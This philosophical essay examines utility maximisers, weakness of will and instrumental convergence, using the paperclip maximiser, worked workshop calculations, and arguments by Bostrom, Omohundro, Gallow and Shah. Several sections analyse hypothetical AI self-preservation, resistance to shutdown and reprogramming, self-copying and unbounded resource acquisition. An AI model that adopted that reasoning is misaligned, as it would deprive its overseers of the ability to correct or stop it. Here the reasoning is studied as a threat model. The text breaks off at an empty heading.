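# Utility maximisers and agents that value outcomes but fail to pursue them

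## What it is to value an outcome and to pursue it

In decision theory, a utility maximiser is an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers use the utility maximiser as a model of a rational person, and writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict what a very capable machine would do. Given its beliefs, such an agent does whatever its values rank highest, so what it pursues always matches what it values.

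People do not reliably pursue what they value. A student can want to finish a dissertation, know that it takes two hours of writing a day, judge that writing is the best use of this evening, and still watch television. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will: intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available act would be better. Whether artificial agents could be akratic is an open question, and it bears on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with widely different goals will pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Defenders of the thesis infer what an agent will do from what would help it, but that inference is reliable only for some kinds of agent.

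### The parts of an agent

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. We explain his trip by saying that he prefers to drink coffee and believes that there is coffee at Starbucks and none in the office. If he lacked either the preference or the belief, the trip would not make sense.

Numbers can represent both. Suppose Franz rates a cappuccino after the walk at 8, a wasted walk at −2 and staying at his desk at 0, and thinks the café is 90 per cent likely to be open. The expected utility of going is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, while that of staying is 0. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes the general formula as the sum, over all the ways *W* the world might be, of *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*). *D*(*W*) measures how well *W* satisfies the agent's desires, and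 *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* on the supposition that the agent performs act *A*.

Besides the sum, Franz needs a choice rule to turn his values and beliefs into an action. One such rule is maximising. Another is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. A satisficer takes an option that is good enough and looks no further. If Franz satisfices and a quiet afternoon at his desk is good enough, he stays there, even though a maximiser with the same values and beliefs would go out. Dietrich and List see no reason in principle why the best explanation of behaviour must take the form of maximising a single function. Which rule people follow is, for them, an empirical question. Ties aside, an agent's beliefs and desires determine what she chooses once we have fixed the rule. This complicates the standard thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's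 *Decision Theory* (2015) reports it, that her beliefs and desires settle the choice completely.

Pursuing an outcome also requires an agent to persist over time. The café is ten minutes away, and throughout the walk Franz must still want the coffee, remember where the café is, and keep walking towards it. If he sits down on a bench in the sun instead, he may have stopped wanting coffee, in which case he no longer has a goal to pursue. Or he may want it as much as before and still think the café is the best place to go. Only in the second case does he value an outcome and fail to pursue it, though a passer-by could not tell the two cases apart by watching him.

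Franz's coffee is a final goal if he wants it for its own sake. Reaching the café is an instrumental goal if he wants to get there because it helps him get the coffee. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses survival as an example. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive. An artificial agent might place none on it, but if its goal concerns the future and it could help achieve that goal by acting later, it has an instrumental reason to survive until then.

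### Two readings of a utility function

Numbers like Franz's 8, −2 and 0 are usually derived from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, for a holiday. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. We can choose a different zero and unit, and her preferences then determine where Bangkok falls. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, for example, Bangkok would be at 4.

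Whether the numbers describe anything psychological therefore depends on what preferences are, and the field is divided on this. On one reading, a preference is a pattern in what the agent chooses, and the utility function summarises those choices. The economist Paul Samuelson wanted to define preference this way and avoid mental states altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists have largely not followed him that far, though the view still has defenders. Dietrich and List direct their paper against two of them, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who in 2008 defended what they called mindless economics. On the other reading, a preference is a judgement, or some comparable state inside the agent, that helps to cause the choice. The utility function then describes a valuation that the agent would have even when it had no effect.

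Only on the second reading can an agent value an outcome and fail to pursue it. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that if choice reveals preference, as the first reading holds, an agent cannot choose one thing and prefer another. Suppose Franz stays at his desk all afternoon, saying that he really ought to go. On the first reading he preferred to stay, and his remark is one more piece of behaviour, so we cannot say that he failed at anything. The review adds that if preferences only summarise choices, they cannot explain what causes them.

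Dietrich and List defend the second reading with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who takes the larger apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and picks the medium. When the host has only the medium and the small one, the guest picks the small. No single ranking of apples produces both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, he may be seeking his host's esteem, or his preferences about apples eaten in company may differ from his preferences about apples themselves. These explanations all fit what he did, but they differ in what he would tell us if he answered truthfully and in what he would do in situations nobody has yet observed. So there is a fact about him that his choices so far do not settle.

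I find this persuasive, but it doesn't demonstrate akrasia, because Sen's guest may well be getting what, all things considered, he most wants. The example supports the existence of a valuation behind the choices, but we need a separate argument to show that the two can conflict.

Not everyone accepts the causal reading, even as psychology. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* sides with the economists in treating preferences as behavioural. It argues that if preferences are mental causes, the models carry commitments that fit neither unreflective decisions nor many choices that people make for good reasons. It proposes inferring more fundamental attitudes, such as desires, from the pattern that preferences form. But valuing an outcome would then consist in having such attitudes, and an agent could still fail to act on them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation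 of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalistic reading for describing agents but holds that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for normative work. Predicting what a machine will do is a descriptive task, so on his view it calls for the causal reading.

### The inference inside instrumental convergence

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that attaining certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He therefore infers what agents are likely to do from what would help them achieve their goals.

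Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both take the sentence apart at this point, but they cut out slightly different second halves. Put together, their versions give three claims about a means such as money or computing power:

- The means would be useful: having it would help the agent to reach its final goals. Gallow calls this the convergent instrumental value thesis, and Thorstad calls it Goal Realization.
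- The means is rational to pursue: seeking it is worth the cost. This is what Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis proper.
- The agent will in fact pursue the means. Thorstad calls this Goal Pursuit, and he distinguishes it from a stronger claim about pursuit on a catastrophic scale.

It takes little for something to count as useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone by definition. But Gallow points out that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them requires no sacrifice, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard those. If power means having more options, its usefulness is less certain, because more options take longer to consider.

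A means can be useful without being rational to pursue, as his own finances show. Being a billionaire might well help him with his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. Let *V* be the value to an agent of having some means, *p* the chance that an attempt to get it succeeds, *c* the cost of the attempt and *b* the value of the best thing the agent could do instead. The means is useful if *V* is greater than zero, but it is rational to pursue only if *pV* − *c* is greater than *b*. If a fortune is worth 1,000, the chance of getting it is one in a thousand and the attempt costs 50, then the attempt has an expected value of −49, which is less than the value of an evening in the garden.

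Talk of incentives obscures the difference between valuing an outcome and pursuing it. The claim that a machine "will be incentivised" to acquire resources may mean that resources would be valuable to it once it had them, or that it would be rational for it to seek them. Gallow objects that people defend the first claim and then assume the second. Bostrom is more careful in places. He says that a technology's benefits must outweigh what the agent gives up to obtain it, and that agents without easy ways of gathering resources may not find the effort worthwhile.

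Some of Gallow's interlocutors answer that these drawbacks will shrink for a superintelligence, so it will accept them where a human would not. He replies that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown. His reply seems right about drawbacks like risk or the neglect of another project. It is weaker for the use of time and materials, since better technology saves both for almost any goal. Even then, what the agent gives up by using them depends on what else it values.

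Now suppose the sum comes out the other way. Bostrom gives filing a tax return as an example of a fairly convergent instrumental goal among humans, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Consider a man who knows this, judges that filing is worth an evening and that tonight is the best evening for it, and spends the night watching football. Filing would be useful to him and, by his own judgement, rational, but he doesn't do it because his choice rule selects football. The third claim depends on what that rule selects, whatever the values of *V*, *p*, *c* and *b*.

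Bostrom uses the tax return to make a different point. He wants to discourage readers from picturing instrumental goals as "drives", tugs that willpower can sometimes resist, because nobody feels a drive to fill in tax forms. That is fair, but the lack of a drive is part of why the man can see a reason to file, not be moved by it, and spend the evening on football.

For more capable agents, Bostrom relies on intelligence to connect valuing an outcome with pursuing it. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons, "and so act in ways that make it more likely to achieve its goals." Greater skill surely helps an agent recognise its reasons, but the argument also assumes that the agent's choice rule leads it to act on them. Bostrom allows,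 in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

Gallow assumes away the gap between valuing an outcome and pursuing it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would do if she were ideally rational. He assumes that she chooses an act if and only if it maximises expected utility, so any result about what is rational for her is also a result about what she does. This suits his purpose of finding out which acts different desires would justify. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) builds the same assumption into its definitions. It defines a ranking of prospects as a strictly convergent instrumental goal if a randomly generated expected utility maximiser is more likely to choose the higher-ranked prospect than the lower-ranked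 one. The paper presents this as a formal version of the idea that agents with most final goals will have instrumental reason to pursue something. The definition does not cover the man with the tax return because, unlike a maximiser, he does not always do what he has most reason to do.

Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising them. He says this may not be obvious, but he does not contest it. His own objection is that agents with several goals may decline a means that is useful for one goal because they care about another. He also observes that later writers, including Leonard Dung and Adam Bales, define instrumental convergence only in terms of usefulness, and then assume or argue that pursuit follows.

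A choice rule that departs from the agent's judgement does not always make the agent seek less. The man who skips his tax return gives up a means he thinks worth having, but another man may keep accumulating money long after concluding that the extra hours of work are not worth it. For this other man, the second claim is false and the third is true.

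## The paperclip maximiser: how one final goal yields intermediate goals

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical machine whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses it to show how much a very intelligent machine's goals could differ from human goals. He expects it to seek raw materials, knowledge and its own survival, but only as means to more paperclips. Unlike the man who skips his tax return, a paperclip maximiser always takes the means it judges worth taking, so the argument for instrumental convergence is strongest for agents of this kind.

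### Four axioms and one scale

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. They considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives various prizes with known probabilities. A prize may itself be a lottery, and a certain prize counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a page on an online forum about rationality and AI, lists their four axioms, which in plain words are:

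- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them, or it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The traveller who did not mind whether she got Bangkok or a 3/4 chance of Cardiff is an example.
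- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order. If the agent prefers 20 paperclips to a coin toss for 30, it also prefers a one-in-ten chance of the 20 to a one-in-ten chance of the toss.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign every prize *O* a number *u*(*O*) such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum, over its prizes, of *u*(*O*) times the probability of *O*.

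*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives a computer-checkable proof that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for such a function to exist.

A machine that cares only about paperclips satisfies completeness because it can compare any two outcomes by counting the paperclips in each. People find some outcomes harder to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Philosophers dispute whether every rational agent must satisfy the axioms, but the paperclip maximiser is defined as an agent that does.

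The spacing of an agent's utilities matters as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks that rain is 60 per cent likely. She rates being dry without an umbrella at 10, being dry with one at 5 and getting wet at 0. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, so she should take it. If her ratings are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth only 4, so she should leave it. We can therefore know that an agent prefers more paperclips to fewer without knowing which risks it will take to get them. Unless stated otherwise, the maximiser below has a utility equal to the number of paperclips, so it is indifferent between 10 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 20 or none.

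An agent with a single utility function compares all outcomes on one scale. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, gives the example of a chess-playing machine whose designers also want it to play checkers. Whenever it is about to act, it has to decide which game to play, and a utility function determines the choice by giving each outcome a weight. The paperclip maximiser values an hour's delay, a ton of steel and a risk of breakdown by their effect on the expected number of paperclips, and it will trade any of them for any other at the rates those values set.

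A paperclip maximiser wants steel only for making paperclips. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* compares this with air travel. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. A strong chess program likewise seems protective of its pawns until giving one up leads to checkmate. If the maximiser also wanted steel for its own sake, it might hoard steel when it could be making paperclips. People do have such separate desires. Curiosity presumably evolved because knowledge helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people want to know things that will never help them to do so.

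A maximiser also always chooses the option it ranks highest. This is an extra assumption, because the theorem is only about preferences. If preferences are judgements, as Dietrich and List hold, an agent could satisfy all four axioms and still choose the option it ranks second. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) make this assumption in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* by defining an agent as something that takes the best strategy available to it.

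The theorem also doesn't establish what goes on inside the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers object that if we can represent someone as maximising expected utility, we can also represent her as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and failing to maximise it. Some utility function will also fit almost any behaviour. So when Bostrom and others predict what a paperclip maximiser will do, they rely on the goal and choice rule they have stipulated for it. They take only the form of its preferences from the theorem.

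### How a means acquires value

Suppose the maximiser runs a workshop and could build a machine tool. The tool is not a paperclip, so the agent places no final value on it. To find what it is worth as a means, start from the last period in which the workshop operates and work back. This is backward induction, and the equation for each step bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s:

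*V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*<sub>t+1</sub>(*s*′) ]

Here *s* is the state of the workshop at the start of period *t*, and *a* is an action open to the agent. Taking that action makes *r*(*s*, *a*) paperclips in that period and leads to state *s*′. *V* is the largest number of paperclips the agent can make from a given state onward, and it is zero after the last period. If the next state is uncertain, the agent uses the expected value of *V*<sub>t+1</sub>. A state in which the agent makes no paperclips can still have a high *V* if it leads to states in which the agent makes many.

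The workshop operates for three periods, and the agent chooses once, in period 1. It can make 10 paperclips in every period, or spend all of period 1 building the tool and then make *g* paperclips in each of the other two.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total | Total if *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Build | 0 | *g* | *g* | 2*g* | 40 |

If *g* = 20, the workshop is worth 20 paperclips with the tool and 10 without it at the start of period 3. At the start of period 2, it is worth 40 with the tool and 20 without. The tool is therefore worth 20 paperclips at the start of period 2, entirely because of what the agent can do with it later. Building it means giving up the 10 paperclips that the agent could have made in period 1. Since 20 is more than 10, the maximiser builds the tool. In general, it does so whenever 2*g* exceeds 30, or *g* exceeds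 15.

The agent would benefit from being given the tool whenever *g* is above 10, because the workshop would become more productive. But when *g* is between 10 and 15, building the tool is not rational. If *g* is 12, for example, building yields 24 and producing yields 30. An example on LessWrong illustrates the same point with plane tickets. A $20,000 ticket would get you to San Francisco, but if another seller charges $400, buying the expensive one is not the best way to pursue your goal.

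The workshop agent has only one choice to make. When an agent will choose again later, backward induction requires it to predict its later choice, and this can stop it from carrying out its best plan. Gallow describes a case in which Sia, who wants only paperclips, faces a predictor that is never wrong. Yesterday the predictor gave her 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would hand one back in the second stage of the game, and otherwise gave her nothing. If she learns the prediction before that stage, she has no reason to hand one back, so she won't, and the predictor will have given her nothing. In the first stage, however, she can give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant of the prediction. If she does, and she always picks the act she would be gladdest to learn she had picked, she will hand one back because doing so is a sign that she received the 100, and she will end up with 9.

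Sia therefore pays the 90, although she would have ended with 99 paperclips if she had paid nothing at first and one later. Gallow contrasts this orthodox view with resolute choice, on which she should adopt the best plan and stick to it even when a later step no longer maximises expected utility. If the orthodox view is right, a maximiser always does the act it ranks highest, but it can be unable to follow the plan it prefers. Sia would still be very different from a weak-willed person, because at each stage she does what she then judges best.

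### From one calculation to a list of goals

Omohundro drew up the earlier lists of goals that most such agents would share. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) names efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) adds that a system will try to improve itself, clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The 2008 paper opens with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom has five categories, all of which follow from the calculation for the workshop: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

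The first intermediate goal is self-preservation. An agent that has built the tool expects to make 40 paperclips in periods 2 and 3. If there is a one-in-four chance that someone will switch it off before then, and nobody else will run the workshop, it expects only 30. A precaution that removes the risk is therefore worth up to 10 paperclips. The risk of being switched off also makes building less attractive, because the agent has to build the tool before it can benefit from it. If the agent has an even chance of surviving period 1, it should build only if *g* exceeds 20.

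If a copy of the agent would run the workshop equally well, switching the agent off would not reduce the number of paperclips made, so the agent would have no reason to prevent it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), also by Omohundro, suggests that agents will make copies of themselves and spread them out so that the loss of any one matters less. But each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its replacement won't make paperclips, its own survival is worth an expected 4 of the 40 paperclips.

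Suppose that after period 1 someone offers to reprogram the agent so that it wants staples. Although the reprogrammed agent would be content with the change, the agent evaluates the offer by its present utility function, which counts the change as replacing 40 paperclips with none. Bostrom regards keeping one's goals as more fundamental than survival for software that can easily copy itself, but he allows exceptions. If a supplier dealt only with agents that value keeping their promises for its own sake, and the deal brought in enough paperclips, the maximiser should acquire that value. It might also delete a part of its utility function that took more resources to store than it was ever likely to be worth. Some philosophers go further and dispute whether having a goal is in itself a reason to keep it.

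Information can also be valued in paperclips. Suppose the agent is unsure how good the tool will be and thinks *g* is equally likely to be 8 or 24. Building then yields 32 paperclips on average and producing yields 30, so it should build. If it could find out *g* beforehand, it would build when *g* was 24, for a total of 48, and produce when *g* was 8, for a total of 30. These average 39, so the information is worth 7 paperclips. Bostrom gives the general rule: the value of information is the best the agent can expect with it, minus the best it can expect without it. In the standard model this is never negative, but it is zero if nothing the agent could learn would change its decision. For example, an agent that knew *g* was either 20 or 24 would build in both cases, so finding out which would be worth nothing.

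The model assumes that other agents cannot see into this agent's mind. Sia was willing to give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant because the predictor could see into hers. Intelligence also has drawbacks, and an agent that can rely on expert advice may not need much of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

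Bostrom defines better technology as a more efficient way of turning inputs into outputs that the agent values, so the tool in the workshop is an example. He weighs the effort of learning to use a technology against its benefits. If learning to use the tool takes all of period 2, the agent gets *g* only once and should build the tool only if *g* exceeds 30. Whether a technology is an improvement also depends on whose goals are considered. Mechanised looms raised cloth output, but the handloom weavers foresaw that their skills would lose their value and may have had good reasons to oppose the looms.

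Extra resources raise later output just as the tool does, and Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would seek them without limit depends on their becoming very easy to acquire. Once it can build a self-copying probe, a single launch could eventually give it the resources of much of the reachable universe. Suppose building the tool in the workshop reduced period 1 output by only 1 paperclip instead of 10. The threshold for *g* would fall from 15 to 10.5, so almost any improvement would make the tool worth building. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would collect resources from elsewhere, to compute better ways of using the planet and to defend it.

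Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalise this argument. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, using the resources it has allocated there, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. Even if nothing in a region directly affects the agent's utility, the region may offer what they call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that produces new resources and uses up none permanently. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually replace the energy used to make them. They prove that if the cheap lunch needs only resources the agent has left idle, adding it to a strategy never lowers the agent's utility, and raises it if the new resources make a better strategy possible elsewhere.

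They conclude that powerful agents will not leave humans alone unless they value the region humans occupy, and that even this may not protect the region. They present the model as a formal statement of Omohundro's intuition and say that readers who find the intuition obvious will find the theorems trivial. The result depends largely on letting the agent act everywhere at once. Gathering idle resources in one region never delays the agent's work in another, so the model leaves out the kind of trade-off the workshop agent faced. Building the workshop took up all of period 1, and the 10 paperclips the agent would otherwise have made were the only reason not to build.

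### Horizon, discounting and limited goals

A longer horizon lowers the threshold for building. Over *N* periods, producing yields 10*N* and building yields *g*(*N* − 1), so the agent should build if *g* exceeds 10*N*/(*N* − 1). This threshold is 20 for two periods, 15 for three, about 11 for ten, and barely more than 10 for a hundred. With only one period, the agent should never build. Since the tool is useful whenever *g* exceeds 10, almost any useful tool is worth building over a long horizon. Bostrom's inference that a useful means is rational to pursue is therefore safest for agents whose goals reach far into the future, as the paperclip maximiser's does.

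Discounting has the opposite effect. If the agent gives each period's output only a fraction *δ* of the weight it gives to the period before, the threshold in the three-period workshop becomes 10 + 10/(*δ* + *δ*²). The threshold is 15.8 when *δ* is 0.9 and 23.3 when it is 0.5. With *g* at 20, the agent builds only if *δ* is above about 0.62. Bostrom mentions a very high discount rate as one reason why even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop some technology.

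Discounting at a constant rate does not, however, make an agent eventually stop expanding. Consider a probe that the agent could launch in 100 million years. From today's standpoint, the resources it would bring in are worth almost nothing, but the resources needed to launch it are discounted by the same factor, so the comparison comes out as it would for a launch today. Discounting affects the decision only through the delay between using those resources and gaining new ones.

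Limiting how much the agent wants can remove its reason to build. If it wants 30 paperclips and places no value on any more, producing already gives it everything it wants. But this holds only while the agent is certain of the outcome. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring the resources to do so. It will stop only if checking has a downside that outweighs the tiny gain. One suggestion on LessWrong is to give the agent a task it can complete with bounded effort and a utility function that penalises its own impact on the world.

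A utility function can also be bounded without ever becoming flat. Let the utility of *n* paperclips be *n*/(*n* + 10), which rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. An agent with this function rates 30 paperclips at 0.75 and 40 at 0.8, so when both outcomes are certain it builds, as the original maximiser does. If the tool instead has a one-in-five chance of never working and leaving the agent with nothing, the original maximiser still builds, since 0.8 × 40 = 32 is more than 30. The agent with the bounded function produces, because building is now worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is less than 0.75. Bounded utility can thus make an agent refuse a risky investment even though it always prefers more paperclips.

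Gallow describes a goal for which investment of this kind is pointless. Sia's only goal is now to deliver a quart of milk to you from the grocery store as soon as possible. She has no need to improve her own mind, develop technology or hoard resources, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay your milk. If the errand takes twenty minutes, spending an hour building a faster vehicle would make her late even if the vehicle then got her there instantly. She would still do well to spend one minute looking up a short cut that saves three, so the example works only for means that take more time to obtain than they save. She also has to survive until she has delivered the milk, but after that her survival has no value to her because nothing she does can affect her goal.

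Instrumental convergence is a thesis about what agents are likely to do, so it allows for exceptions, and Gallow does not offer the errand as a refutation of it. He proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. Under LessWrong's definition, a strategy would count as convergent if it seemed to be part of the best available policy for at least 90 per cent of utility functions. The site's argument for including resource acquisition is that only a minority of goals can be satisfied with a small, bounded effort, and that engineers would have to build agents with such goals deliberately. But there are infinitely many utility functions on both sides, so a figure like 90 per cent has no meaning until someone specifies how to weight them.

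## The twitching robot: what behaviour shows about values

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to a popular argument about advanced AI using the example of a robot whose motors run off a random number generator. The robot twitches until a part wears out. Nobody would say that it is trying to achieve anything, yet there is a utility function that it maximises perfectly. The paperclip maximiser has a goal and a choice rule because Bostrom stipulated both, but we have to infer those of a real machine or person from evidence, most of which is behaviour.

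### Shah's argument

The argument Shah opposes starts from coherence. An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. An incoherent agent will sometimes choose a plan when another would have served it at least as well in every case and better in some. A machine much cleverer than us would notice such mistakes before we did, so we should expect it to look coherent to us, and therefore to look like a utility maximiser. Shah accepts every step of the argument except the last, which is that utility maximisers seek resources and resist being switched off.

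A history is everything that happens from start to finish, including what the agent does. Suppose the robot twitches left or right once a second for ten seconds, which allows 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 sequences. We can assign a utility of 1 to the history containing the sequence it produces and 0 to every other history. Nothing the robot could have done would have scored higher, so it has maximised this function. The same method works for a person, a thermostat or a rock. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, accepts on its page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

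Shah uses a slightly different function, which also covers what the agent would do after histories that never occur. The agent gets 1 each time it does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot's twitch in the fifth second will snap a cable and stop it for good. Twitching as usual earns 5 points, while holding still for that second and then carrying on earns 9. A maximiser of this function would hold still, but the robot doesn't. To fix this, the function has to give the agent no more points after it first departs from its usual behaviour. Without that change, the function describes a robot that wants to go on twitching and so has a reason to protect its cables.

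The axioms do not exclude functions like these. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so in a world without chance they require little more than a consistent ranking, and no behaviour can show that an agent ranks whole histories inconsistently. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over cocoa on Tuesday and cocoa over tea on Wednesday. These choices fit a consistent ranking of histories, even though they look circular, because tea on Monday and tea on Wednesday belong to different histories and he never faced the same option twice.

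Every behaviour therefore maximises some utility function, including behaviour that is not aimed at anything. So knowing that a machine maximises some utility function doesn't tell us whether it will pursue outcomes. We can write down the robot's function only after it has twitched, so we can't use it to predict the next twitch. The function also gives the robot no general reason to survive. If the robot in fact breaks at noon, a history in which it lasts until one o'clock scores 0. A robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would be far more worrying, because it would have a use for spare parts and a secure power supply.

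Intelligence does not guarantee that a machine pursues goals. Shah describes a machine with a component that forecasts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the machine does. The machine would know how to bring about many outcomes but pursue none of them. He agrees that nobody would build it, and he thinks people probably will build machines that pursue goals, but this is a prediction about engineers that the axioms do not imply. In his 2008 paper, Omohundro assumes that AIs pursue goals, because he defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish.

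Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer accidentally assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The fear makes sense for functions that describe a broad goal and get part of it wrong.

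His conclusion is about what the axioms permit. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that the axioms permit.

### Making the description informative

Utility functions are more informative if we restrict what they can depend on. One proposal is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, with no record of what the agent did to bring it about. Suppose the robot's arm can be up or down, and the robot gets utility each second from the arm's position. If it prefers one position, it should move the arm there and leave it. Constantly waving the arm is optimal only if the robot doesn't care where the arm is, in which case anything else it might do is optimal too.

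Assumptions about resources have a similar effect. A bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and if we assume that it uses this energy efficiently, we get predictions that could turn out to be false. Shah agrees that such assumptions are often easy to justify for a particular system, but they concern what the agent cares about and do not follow from the axioms. People also care about more than states. A marathon runner wants to have run the distance, so a lift to the finishing line would not do. If we restrict utility to states because engineers build machines to get results, then this fact about engineers, rather than coherence, gives us most of our reason to expect the machine to pursue outcomes.

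We can also ask what the agent would do if things were different. Take two machines in the three-period workshop, where the tool raises output from 10 paperclips a period to *g*. One machine values paperclips, but gives each period's output half the weight of the period before. The other follows a fixed routine and makes 10 paperclips a period whatever happens. When *g* is 20, both make paperclips from the start, and an onlooker can't tell them apart. When *g* is 30, building the tool is worth 22.5 to the discounting machine and producing is worth 17.5, so it builds the tool, while the other machine still makes 10 paperclips a period.

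A function that gives 1 to a single history does not explain this difference, because it scores everything the machine might do in other circumstances at 0. Shah's version covers every circumstance, but for the discounting machine it only lists what the machine does in each. We credit that machine with a goal because one short description covers the whole list: it values paperclips, but those in each period half as much as those in the period before.

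This suggests preferring simple utility functions. In one version of this idea, a system has a goal if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximiser. Asking which moves would win helps predict what a good chess program will do. But a program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict a robot with a regular twitch, and it is shorter than one that models the universe, works out the consequences of each movement and picks those that score 1.

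Shah worries that tests of this kind partly measure our own ignorance. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but that gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. The objection is fair if "best" means most convenient for a particular observer. It is weaker against tests based on program length, because changing the programming language alters all the lengths by at most a fixed amount, though that amount can be large.

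Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, points out that a simple agent may have no simple utility function. If a noticeable share of its actions are random, any simple function we propose will sooner or later conflict with one of them. Suppose a machine chooses between two acts a thousand times, and each time has a one-in-ten chance of taking the act that makes fewer paperclips. To count it as a maximiser, we need a utility function that specifies the hundred or so choices where it made fewer paperclips, which takes about 470 bits on average. After a million choices it takes about 470,000 bits, although the machine is no more complicated than before.

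Ngo offered this as a reason to doubt that most utility functions lead to instrumental convergence. He expected people to reply that such a machine maximises a simple function but sometimes acts at random. That description is much shorter, and it separates the agent's values from an imperfect choice rule. One could instead describe the machine as a perfect maximiser by labelling each random act and assigning utility to the labels. But an agent that followed moral rules, or picked options in alphabetical order, would then need its own labels, and Ngo concludes that it would be better to study how agents choose directly. He seems right, because we need some division between values and choice rule to describe anyone who values an outcome and fails to pursue it, although we cannot determine from behaviour where to make that division.

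### One evening, several explanations

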